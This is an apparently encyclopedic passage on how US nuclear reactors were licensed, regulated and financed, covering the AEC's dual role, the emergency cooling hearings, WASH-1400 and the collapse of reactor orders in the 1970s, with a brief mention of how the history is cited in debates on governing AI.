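# Nuclear power regulation and the reactor construction slowdown: lessons for governing AI and other high-risk technologies

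## How reactors are licensed, built and paid for

Nuclear power is electricity made from the heat released when uranium atoms split. Companies have sold it since the 1950s, and governments have regulated it for as long because a reactor builds up a large stock of radioactive material that could harm people far outside the plant. In the United States, a federal safety regulator decides whether a company may build a plant and, later, whether it may run it. This regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since. State commissions decide how much of the cost the company may collect from its customers. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and construction starts had ended in much of Western Europe by the late 1980s. How far regulation caused this is still disputed, on accounting as much as engineering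 grounds.

### Inside a light-water reactor

A nuclear plant, like a coal plant, boils water to make steam, which drives a turbine connected to a generator. The Office of Nuclear Energy, in *NUCLEAR 101* (2025), counted 94 commercial reactors in the United States, all of them light-water reactors. These use ordinary water both to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, enough to keep the chain reaction going.

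The uranium sits in small ceramic pellets inside sealed metal tubes called fuel rods. More than 200 rods make up an assembly, and a couple of hundred assemblies make up the core, which stands under water in a thick steel vessel. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, slide in among the fuel to slow or stop the reaction. In about a third of American reactors, the water boils in the vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. The rest are pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water under enough pressure to stop it from boiling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Pressurized Water Reactors* describes a typical layout, in which the hot water flows through a steam generator, boils water in a separate loop there, and returns to the core.

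A reactor keeps producing heat after control rods stop the chain reaction, because the fragments of split atoms release energy as they decay. The Department of Energy, in *Decay Heat* (1992), put this decay heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. After that it falls much more slowly and stays significant for weeks or months. A reactor running at 1,000 megawatts therefore still gives off about 70 megawatts just after it stops, and something has to carry that heat away. A coal plant has no comparable source of heat once its fire is out.

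According to Walker (2004), *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored, reactor experts in the 1960s and 1970s worried most about a break in a large pipe. After such a break, the cooling water escapes, the core can overheat within seconds, and decay heat alone is then enough to melt the fuel. This meltdown frees radioactive material that the solid fuel had held in place.

Emergency core cooling systems then flood the core with water from another supply. Their pumps need electricity, so plants keep diesel generators on site in case the outside grid fails. If the emergency cooling also fails, the steel vessel, which is three to ten inches thick, may still hold the molten fuel. The containment, a steel and concrete building with walls three to five feet thick, surrounds all of this equipment and is meant to keep in whatever escapes the vessel.

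Designers at first counted on the containment to hold even if the whole core melted. Then utilities began to order much larger plants, which produce more decay heat. In 1967 an AEC task force led by William Ergen, a safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, concluded that a loss of coolant could lead to a breach of the containment if emergency cooling did not work as designed. The regulator could therefore no longer rely on the containment alone when it licensed a large plant. The public's protection now depended heavily on emergency cooling equipment, and Walker notes that engineers had very little experience with it.

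### The two-step licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a company to get a construction permit before building a nuclear plant and an operating licence before running it. Nearly every American reactor now in service went through this two-step procedure, and applicants can still use it.

To get the permit, the company submits a safety analysis that covers the plant's design, its site, possible accidents and the features that would prevent or limit them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the next steps. Staff check the application against the regulations and assess the plant's environmental effects. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts, reviews the application separately. A board of one lawyer and two technically qualified members then holds a public hearing, which the law requires.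 Local residents or campaign groups may petition to join as full parties, with their own lawyers and witnesses.

At this stage the regulator approves only a preliminary design. Engineers complete the final design while the plant is being built, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. During construction the company applies for its operating licence with a final safety analysis, and the staff and the advisory committee review the plant again. This time there is a hearing only if someone with an interest in the outcome requests one and the request is granted.

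The arrangement had an advantage for a young technology, because companies could start building before every technical question was settled. But the decisive review came after the company had spent most of the money, and the regulator could then ask for changes to finished work or even refuse the licence. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says concern about refusal led to the later reform. Opponents of nuclear power also disliked the procedure, because they thought the AEC and the NRC were so committed to licensing plants that the hearings gave only an appearance of public participation.

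Since 1989 a company has been able to apply instead for a combined licence, a single approval to build and operate. The application must contain essentially the information required for an operating licence, along with a list of inspections and tests and the results needed to pass them. Before the plant starts up, the NRC checks that the builder has met those criteria, and objectors can get a hearing only on whether it has. The company may also use a standard design the NRC has already certified, or a site it has already approved, and the licence hearing does not reopen those questions. These rules shift disputes to before construction starts. By 1989, however, American utilities had ordered no reactor for more than ten years, so the change came too late for the plants of the boom.

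### Regulated rates and the prudence review

Investor-owned utilities supplied about three-quarters of American electricity in this period. Each had a franchise to serve its area and a duty to meet all the demand there, and a state commission set its prices. In simplified form the commission worked from a sum:

yearly revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

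The rate base is the original cost of the utility's plant, less the depreciation already charged. Once a reactor enters the rate base, customers repay its cost over decades, plus a return on the part not yet repaid. Two Supreme Court decisions, in 1923 and 1944, established that the return should match what companies of comparable risk earn.

Under this method a plant costs customers most when it is new. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a study for Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984), gives the example of a $2 billion reactor that replaces an old oil-fired plant. In its first year the reactor saves $263 million of fuel, but the capital charge is $471 million, so customers pay $208 million more than before. By the fifth year the fuel savings exceed the capital charge, and over thirty years customers pay much less than they would have if the oil plant had kept running.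 The later savings were of little help to a commissioner with a four- or five-year term. When a small utility added a large plant to its rate base, rates could rise by 20 to 30% in a single year.

Until a plant enters the rate base, the utility normally collects nothing for it. The utility records the cost of the money it has tied up as an allowance for funds used during construction, which counts as earnings but brings in no cash. By the early 1980s these allowances made up almost half of the industry's reported return on equity. Some commissions eased the cash shortage by letting utilities charge customers for part of the unfinished work. Others refused or were barred from doing so. Eight states had banned the practice by law or referendum, and in California a utility could charge nothing for a plant until it ran (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Meanwhile, Burns, Poling and colleagues (1985)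 found in *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s* that construction work in progress rose from 8% of private utilities' net plant in 1967 to 36% in 1983.

A commission could also hold a prudence review and exclude spending it judged imprudent from the rate base, leaving shareholders to bear the loss. The commission is supposed to judge whether a decision was reasonable given what managers knew or could have known at the time, without using hindsight. Burns and colleagues counted nine state cases that made significant use of the prudence test in the thirty years before 1974, and forty-two in the ten years after. Commissions often combined it with an older test, whether the plant was "used and useful" to customers, and the two could give opposite results. A reactor that ran well after a huge cost overrun was useful even if its managers had been imprudent, while an abandoned reactor was not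 useful even if the decision to start it had been sound.

New York's commission excluded $1.395 billion of the cost of the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Three dissenting commissioners would have excluded at least $1.875 billion, according to Justice Yesawich's opinion in the case that followed. Louisiana's commission disallowed $1.4 billion of the cost of the River Bend plant, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Gulf States Utilities v. PSC*. The owner of Diablo Canyon in California agreed to a settlement likely to return about $3.5 billion of the $5.5 billion it had spent.

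Commissions were usually more lenient with utilities over cancelled plants. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined 33 abandoned units and found that commissions had most often made customers and taxpayers bear most of the loss. The large disallowances came in the 1980s, after utilities had stopped ordering reactors, so they cannot explain why orders stopped. They may have helped keep orders from resuming. Burns and colleagues warned at the time that strict use of the test could lead utilities to invest as little as possible.

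### Overnight cost and interest during construction

A plant earns little or nothing until it runs, so its final cost depends on how long it takes to build. Analysts therefore separate overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if it were built instantly and without interest, from interest during construction, which is the financing charge that accumulates before the plant opens.

Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $2.0 billion, and the utility spends it in N equal sums, one at the end of each year, at a yearly interest rate r. The first sum gathers interest for N − 1 years, the next for N − 2, and the last for none. Adding up the series gives the overnight cost multiplied by

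((1 + r)^N − 1) / (rN)

Over six years at 8%, the factor is 0.587/0.48, or 1.22, and the plant costs about $2.4 billion. Over twelve years at 12%, the factor is 2.896/1.44, or 2.01, and the same plant costs about $4.0 billion, even though it requires no more materials.

| Construction time | 8% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $2.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 12 years | $3.2 billion | $4.0 billion |

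Doubling the six-year schedule at 8% adds about $0.7 billion, and raising the rate to 12% without extending the schedule adds about $0.3 billion. Making both changes adds $1.6 billion, because the higher rate compounds for twice as long. Both schedules are plausible. According to figures cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, plants with construction permits from 1966 to 1971 took about 60 to 80 months to reach commercial operation, and those with permits from the next three years averaged 120 months.

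Part of the $4.0 billion reflects inflation, however. Interest rates were high in the 1970s and early 1980s largely because inflation was high, and a lender who charges 12% while prices rise by 7% earns a real return of only about 5%. At 5%, twelve years of construction multiply the cost by 1.33 instead of 2.01. The Office of Technology Assessment also calculated an increase of 33% in constant dollars for that case, compared with 200% in current dollars, which include the rising price of labour and materials as well. Comparing final bills from different years without correcting for inflation therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of delay. Interest also does not account for the whole rise in reactor costs, since overnight cost rose steeply too.

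### The boom, the slowdown and the argument about AI

Utilities ordered only 22 reactors between 1955 and 1965. Fixed-price offers from the manufacturers then helped set off a rush of orders, with 68 from 1966 to 1968 and, on Walker's count, a record 44 in 1973, when the AEC expected more than 1,000 reactors by the year 2000. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine as demand for electricity weakened and capital grew scarce, according to a government report quoted in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019). They completed none of the reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978, and then ordered no more for decades. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, after the decline had begun. By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 units, or 45% of all the reactor capacity they had ordered. In much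 of Western Europe the slowdown came during the 1980s, while France and South Korea went on building.

People who write about artificial intelligence use this history in three ways. Some treat the reactor licence as a model, because it requires a company to show a public authority that its plant is safe before running it. Others see the cancelled orders as a warning that safety rules can accumulate until they stifle a useful technology. Some who want advanced AI slowed or stopped cite the same cancellations as proof that a rich country can reject a powerful technology and manage without it.

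## The Atomic Energy Commission, promoter and regulator of reactors, 1954 to 1975

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both licensing American reactors and getting them built. For the next twenty years its five commissioners subsidised nuclear power, argued for it in public and decided which plants were safe enough to run. Opponents of nuclear power blamed this double role for lax regulation, while the industry complained that the AEC regulated too much.

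### One agency with two duties

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a government monopoly and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), chiefly to build weapons and guard the technology. In 1954, Congress passed a new Act that let private companies own reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) argues that Cold War prestige mattered more in this decision than electricity did. Officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would build useful power reactors first, although forecasts showed that the United States had no pressing need for them. The 1954 Act told the AEC to encourage private companies to build reactors, protect the public from radiation and continue making weapons.

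In January 1955 the AEC announced a demonstration programme in which private companies would pay for nuclear plants. The AEC offered to do research in its own laboratories, pay for some of the companies' research and lend them nuclear fuel free for seven years. Utilities were interested but cautious, since coal was cheap and nobody could rule out a serious accident. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, wanted faster progress. In 1956 Congress narrowly rejected a bill that would have made the AEC build six reactors itself. The commissioners, who preferred private ownership, now had to show that companies would build reactors voluntarily, and they worried about anything that might discourage them. One commissioner, Willard Libby, had warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

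In 1956, for example, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about light-water reactors, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. While the staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners then granted a "conditional" permit by three votes to one and refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue one before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

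Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to publish the advisory committee's reports on licence applications and to hold a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same bill, the Price-Anderson Act, contained the accident insurance scheme it wanted.

### How the AEC judged safety

Because there was so little operating experience, the AEC's staff and advisers judged each application separately. They considered how far the site was from large towns and whether the plant would protect people nearby in a "maximum credible accident", the worst accident they thought could realistically happen. For light-water reactors this came to mean a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The reviewers made pessimistic assumptions at each stage of the analysis to allow for what they did not know.

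This approach rested on defence in depth, the principle of placing several barriers and backup systems between the radioactive material and the public so that no single failure lets it out. In a light-water reactor, the layers run from the fuel and its metal cladding out to the containment building. As long as the containment was sure to hold, nobody had to calculate how often the inner layers would fail.

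In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated, in a study for the AEC known as WASH-740, that an accident in which every layer of protection failed could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts on the odds, and their answers came to around one in a million per reactor per year, but it admitted that nobody knew the true figure. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes an attempt to update this work in 1964 and 1965. Reactors were larger by then, and the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. From the short operating record, a contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of running a reactor, which allowed for up to two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion, a range so wide that the AEC's staff considered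 it useless. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue for it.

Meanwhile, manufacturers were selling much larger plants. In 1963 General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money on it but win customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, called "turnkey" because the buyer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. They also told utilities that bigger plants would produce cheaper power. Designs grew from 500 to 1,100 megawatts in a few years, although engineers had operating experience only with units of 200 megawatts or less. The AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors between the Oyster Creek order and the plant's opening in 1969. Builders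 of coal plants had also been scaling up since the 1950s, and some of their biggest units were running badly by the late 1960s, but a coal plant that ran badly did not threaten the surrounding county.

The AEC's regulatory staff could not keep up with its licensing and inspection work, which grew roughly sevenfold between 1965 and 1970 while the staff grew by about half. In 1969 only three people were reviewing emergency cooling designs for the new plants, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*.

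Larger reactors also weakened two protections the AEC had relied on, distance and containment. Utilities wanted to build closer to their customers, and the AEC rejected sites in the middle of cities but accepted suburban ones, so distance protected fewer people. William Ergen's task force found in 1967 that containment had also become less certain. Manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion to their reactors.

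Some of the AEC's advisers wanted stronger containments. General Electric argued instead for emergency cooling with so many backups that a meltdown could be ruled out, and Ergen's task force agreed. The AEC relaxed its containment rules, though not as far as the company wanted. Its draft design rules of 1965 had required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" against that failure, but it also required more backup for pumps, electric power and other active equipment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that the AEC had until then been able to treat a disaster as impossible. Afterwards it could say only that one was very unlikely, and it had no reliable way to calculate the probability.

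### The emergency cooling hearings, 1972–73

Since the early 1960s the AEC had planned to build a test reactor in Idaho to find out what happens when a core loses its water. The project fell behind because of poor management, a design change, and the AEC's decision to move money from safety research to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971 researchers ran smaller preliminary tests on a model core 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. They heated the model with electricity, let its cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

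The model differed from a real reactor in layout and size, so the tests did not prove that real emergency cooling would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, and the AEC was relying on the same kind of calculation to license plants.

For a time the AEC withheld the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. The committee was pressing the agency to license plants faster, and AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder. In June 1971, before its own task force finished studying the problem, the AEC issued interim rules. The most important one limited the temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel to 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident. Cladding that overheats can turn brittle and shatter, and the core may then collapse into a mass that water cannot cool. News of the tests leaked anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small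 group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that emergency cooling was likely to fail and called the rules meaningless. The AEC had more than fifty licence applications waiting and did not want to argue the point in each one, so it opened a single national hearing in January 1972.

The AEC allowed its critics to question witnesses under oath. Their technical expert, Daniel Ford, had studied economics and taught himself reactor engineering. Ford questioned Milton Shaw, who headed the AEC's reactor research and had forbidden scientists working on the cooling experiments to discuss them with the regulatory staff. According to Walker, Shaw repeatedly failed to say which experiments supported the AEC's assumptions.

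The AEC's own experts did more damage to its case. Several members of the regulatory staff, along with researchers at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, doubted that the interim rules gave enough protection. They worried most about the computer programs that predicted how a core would cool, because nobody had checked them against full-scale tests. Weinberg wrote to the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, that he had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations". Tests at Oak Ridge also suggested that hot cladding could swell enough to block the flow of water. Industry lawyers then got some of the doubters to admit mistakes in their own calculations, which made the interim rules look better. Most of these experts thought the AEC had not shown its rules to be safe, a weaker claim than the critics' view that the rules were indefensible.

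The hearing took 125 days and produced 22,380 pages of transcript. The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200°F (1,204°C). It also required designs in which swollen or broken cladding would not block the cooling water, and it set new conditions for the computer models. The staff expected some plants to have to reduce their power by as much as 20%. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the changes cosmetic and said reductions of 50% or more were needed. Industry officials said the cost might be prohibitive and the changes would add little safety.

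Researchers finished the larger tests in 1978. Emergency cooling worked better than expected in all of them, and Invention & Technology reports that core temperatures stayed below the calculated ones. The results largely justified the AEC's confidence, at least for the accidents the researchers tested. But the AEC had approved dozens of large plants before anyone had that evidence.

### Calvert Cliffs and the end of the AEC

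As the dispute over cooling grew, a court changed the scope of reactor licensing. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment. The AEC interpreted this narrowly. It proposed to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, to let its licensing boards discuss environmental questions only if someone raised them, and to put off such reviews until March 1971. It believed that nuclear plants were cleaner than coal plants, and it feared that more reviews would slow licensing further.

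Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the Act. The AEC now had to make its own assessment of each plant's effects, including harm unrelated to radiation, such as that from warm water discharged into rivers and bays. The ruling covered plants already being built as well as new applications, so utilities with nearly finished reactors faced another review before they could run them. Schlesinger chose not to appeal, and told industry executives that October that the AEC would no longer fight their political and commercial battles for them.

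The time needed to plan, build and start a plant rose from about seven years in 1967 to nine or ten in 1973. The extra reviews were one cause. Plants were also becoming more complicated, more people were contesting licences, and strikes, shortages of materials and trouble raising money held up construction.

By this time even the AEC's supporters thought it should be split. President Nixon proposed the split in June 1973, mainly to organise energy research during a fuel shortage. Industry representatives hoped a separate regulator would win public trust and issue licences faster, while critics hoped it would be stricter. The AEC's last chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, supported the plan. The Senate wanted to pay for technical help for citizens who challenged licences, but Chet Holifield, a congressman who had long championed nuclear power, got that provision removed. President Ford signed the Energy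 Reorganization Act in October 1974. The following January the AEC's research programmes went to a new energy agency and its licensing work went to the NRC.

There is good evidence that promotion distorted the AEC's safety decisions. In 1956 the commissioners approved a reactor despite their own advisers' serious doubts, because they wanted a visible success. Later the AEC took money from safety research to pay for breeder reactors, and it hid test results that might have slowed licensing.

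But the AEC also kept making its rules stricter, often over the industry's objections. In 1961 it lowered the radiation limits it had introduced four years earlier. In 1971, after two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory claimed that radiation at the existing limits could cause thousands of cancers a year, it proposed design targets that would cut the permitted releases from plants about a hundredfold. The AEC rejected the scientists' estimates, and most plants already released far less than the rules allowed, but it tightened the targets anyway. In 1972 it made several plants reduce power because their fuel was damaged, and in 1974 it ordered the operators of 21 reactors to shut them down within sixty days and check for cracked pipes.

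Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC considered promotion more urgent than safety, but never more important. They wrote as NRC historians, which may have made them sympathetic to the agency's predecessor, but their account explains this mixed record fairly well. The AEC took safety problems seriously once it knew about them. It was much less willing to look for them when the findings might delay the programme, and the biggest changes usually came after outsiders had forced public discussion of a safety question.

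The split removed the conflict of interest at the top, since the new commissioners had no reactor programme to protect. It changed less among the staff, because nearly all of the NRC's roughly 2,000 employees had worked for the AEC's regulatory side. Within days of opening, the NRC ordered operators to shut down 23 reactors at once for more pipe inspections, a tougher version of what the AEC had done a few months before. Within about a year, industry lawyers said something was seriously wrong with the NRC, and critics said it was the old AEC under a new name.

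### WASH-1400 and the Browns Ferry fire

The NRC also inherited an unfinished attempt to calculate how likely a reactor accident was. People wanted such a calculation because engineering judgement could not settle large disagreements about how likely failures were. In 1969, for example, a consultant to the AEC's advisers asked how often control rods would fail to shut down a reactor when needed. The AEC's staff put the chance at about one in 1,000 each time, while General Electric put it at less than one in 400 trillion.

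In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a study that became known as WASH-1400. The commissioners wanted to replace the frightening figures in WASH-740 with something that would reassure the public. One of them, James Ramey, tried for months to stop Rasmussen from estimating deaths. Saul Levine, the AEC official who managed the work day to day, cared more about giving regulators a better tool. The project employed nearly 60 experts and cost several million dollars. The NRC describes the result as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment.

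The method combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence. For a very small tree with invented numbers, suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, emergency cooling then fails one time in 10,000, and after a meltdown the containment fails one time in ten.

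| Emergency cooling | Containment | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not tested | 1/1,000 × 9,999/10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 9/10 | About 1 in 11 million |
| Fails | Fails | 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 100 million |

Analysts calculate the probability of each branch with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. A plant that needs only one of its two cooling pumps loses cooling only if both fail. If each pump fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. Analysts repeat this for thousands of valves, pumps, switches and human actions, then add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a meltdown.

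In August 1974, Rasmussen's team published a draft study that estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year, roughly sixty times the one in a million that experts had long quoted. At that rate, the 1,000 reactors that the AEC had expected by 2000 would have a meltdown about every 17 years. The study also found that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. It identified the greatest danger as small leaks, human mistakes and single causes that disabled several systems at once, whereas the AEC's licensing reviews had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Wellock considers this last finding the study's most valuable result.

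The final version came out in October 1975. Its summary compared reactor accidents to plane crashes, dam failures and earthquakes, and found the risk from reactors very small. Critics objected that the summary compared well-measured risks with very uncertain ones. In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low.

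Errors can build up quickly in the small tree above. If each of its three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the chance of the worst outcome could be anywhere from about one in 4 million to one in 2.7 billion. Even that range leaves out accidents the analysts failed to imagine. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on March 22, 1975, had already shown how the multiplication could go wrong. Workers were looking for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall, using their usual method of holding up a lighted candle to see whether the flame moved. The foam sealing the gap was more flammable than the design allowed. A draught pulled the flame into it, and the fire spread along the cables. It burned for about seven hours, partly because the staff were afraid that water would cause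 short circuits.

The fire damaged about 2,000 cables. It knocked out all emergency core cooling in one reactor and part of it in a second, because systems meant to back each other up had cables in the same place. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the example above, suppose that a fire or some other shared fault disables both pumps one time in 1,000. Emergency cooling then fails about eleven times as often as before, and adding a third pump on the same cables would barely help. The consultant who raised the question of control rods in 1969 had named an electrical fire as one possible cause of such a failure.

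Both reactors shut down safely, and no radioactive material escaped. Operators kept the cores covered with water using other pumps that still worked. The NRC's investigators, led by Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who had recruited Rasmussen, took this as proof that defence in depth worked. Ford replied that an electrician with a candle had refuted the industry's claims about backup systems. The spare layers did prevent a meltdown, as Hanauer argued, but the fire supports Ford's criticism of the assumption that they would fail separately.

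The NRC then wrote new fire protection rules, mostly about design, materials and equipment. Hanauer's group had also found that the staff were poorly trained to fight a fire. The control room telephones had gone dead, and the local sheriff had not heard about the fire until it was over. Walker writes that the NRC knew about these weaknesses but did not treat them as problems that other plants might share.

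## The collapse of American reactor orders in the 1970s

American utilities ordered more reactors in 1972 and 1973 than in any other two years, but by 1975 they had almost stopped ordering them. This comparison uses the order counts in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Other counts differ by a reactor or two, and an earlier study by the same agency lists 41 orders for 1973.

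| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

The collapse began in 1974. By that September, utilities had deferred 70 reactors, about half of all nuclear projects. Licensing was getting faster at the time. According to the AEC report that Davis quotes, the agency had cut the wait for a construction permit to 19 months. From 1975 to 1978 the NRC issued 46 construction permits, while utilities ordered only 13 reactors.

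American utilities cancelled all 41 reactors they ordered from 1974 to 1978. The yearly totals do not show which orders were cancelled, but the Office of Technology Assessment found in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* that utilities had cancelled or indefinitely deferred all 13 reactors ordered from 1975 on. Davis, using a 1985 industry history, found that they completed none of the 1974 orders either. Writers on nuclear power often say that utilities cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, but this is wrong about later orders. Georgia Power ordered two reactors in 2008 and opened them in 2023 and 2024 as Vogtle 3 and 4, reusing the names of two units it had cancelled in 1974.

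The claim also leaves out most of the cancellations. Utilities eventually cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered by 2003. If 41 of the cancelled reactors were ordered from 1974 to 1978, the other 83 were ordered in 1973 or earlier, or nearly two in five of all reactors ordered up to then.

### Forecasts of 7% growth

Utilities that ordered reactors in 1973 were planning for the electricity demand they expected in the early 1980s. Most forecast demand by extending a trend line, without allowing for changes in the economy or in the price of electricity. Demand had grown steadily from 1960 to 1972, by 7.1% a year, a rate that doubles it every ten years.

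The Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised the price of oil, which many power plants burned, and so raised the price of electricity. It also helped push the economy into recession. Customers used less electricity than the utilities had expected, and demand grew by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982.

A small change in the growth rate of demand makes a large difference over ten years. Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts and a capacity of 12,000 megawatts, which gives it a 20% reserve. After ten years, peak demand is about 19,700 megawatts at 7% annual growth (10,000 × 1.07^10) and about 13,400 megawatts at 3% (10,000 × 1.03^10).

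| Growth per year | Peak after ten years | Capacity needed | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 19,700 MW | 23,600 MW | 11,600 MW |
| 3% | 13,400 MW | 16,100 MW | 4,100 MW |

The utility now needs 7,500 megawatts less, the output of about seven large reactors, and its need for new plants has fallen by almost two-thirds. National peak demand in 1973, estimated from the 1982 figure, was about 340,000 megawatts. The same fall in growth would remove the need for some 250,000 megawatts nationally, more than the roughly 217,000 megawatts of all the reactors that utilities had ordered and not cancelled by the end of 1974.

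Utilities took years to accept that growth in electricity demand had slowed for good. In 1973 the south-eastern companies forecast growth of 9.6% a year. They still forecast 6% in 1977 and did not lower this to 2.8% until 1981. This helps to explain why cancellations continued for so long after orders had dried up. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most states approved utilities' investments with minimal scrutiny of the forecasts behind them. Meanwhile, plants ordered during the boom kept opening. Utilities generally want generating capacity about 20% above peak demand. Their average reserve rose from 21% in 1973 to a peak of about 37%, and was still 33% in 1982.

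Where utilities burned a lot of oil, a new reactor could still have paid for itself by replacing expensive fuel, even if electricity demand stayed flat. The Energy Information Administration concluded in its 1983 study that many of the cancelled plants would have benefited customers for this reason. But their owners would have had to find the money to build them.

### Why utilities could not raise the money

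In 1965 private utilities raised about 30% of the capital they needed from investors and the rest from their own earnings and depreciation. By 1980 they had to raise 53% from investors, and the yearly sum had risen from $1.8 billion to $21.9 billion. Inflation accounts for part of that increase. It also made lenders demand higher interest rates, and the yield on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7% to 13.4%.

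State commissions were slow to raise electricity rates. They commonly set rates from a past year's costs, so when prices were rising quickly, the new rates were too low by the time customers paid them. Commissioners also disliked approving one increase after another. From 1973 to 1981, commissions allowed utilities an average return of 13.3% on shareholders' money, but the companies earned only 10.9%. Many utilities could pass on higher fuel costs automatically but had to wait for a rate case to recover higher capital costs, which gave them a reason to keep burning fuel in old plants.

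Lower earnings then made borrowing harder. The terms of existing bonds generally barred a utility from issuing more unless it earned about twice its interest bill. The average utility's earnings fell from 5.5 times its interest bill in 1965 to 2.6 times in 1980. Over the same period, the share of utilities with a bond rating above Baa, the lowest investment grade, fell from 89% to 37%.

Utilities could raise money by selling new shares, but this hurt existing shareholders if the shares sold for less than the book value of the assets behind them. For example, a utility with $100 million of assets, all paid for by shareholders, and a million shares would earn $11 per share at an 11% return. If investors wanted a higher return and would pay only $70 per share, the utility would have to sell another million shares to raise $70 million for a new plant. It would then earn $18.7 million on $170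 million of assets, but only $9.35 per share. On average, utility shares sold for 2.3 times book value in 1965, 1.3 times in 1970 and 0.8 times in 1975. Once the ratio fell below 1.0, managers who wanted to protect their shareholders had good reason to build as little as possible.

Interest rates alone do not fit the timing of the collapse well. Bond yields almost doubled between 1965 and 1970, during the ordering boom, and short-term rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, after new orders had already stopped. The fall in utility share prices below book value fits better, because it came in 1974. Financial trouble and falling demand also reinforced each other. A utility short of cash could cancel a reactor without risking blackouts only if it no longer expected to need the power.

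The experience of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, helps partly separate the effect of weaker expected demand from that of financing problems. The company had no shareholders and no trouble raising capital, but it still cancelled four reactors in 1982 because it had lowered its demand forecasts so far that it did not expect to need them for many years.

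### The reasons utilities gave, and the coal plants they cancelled

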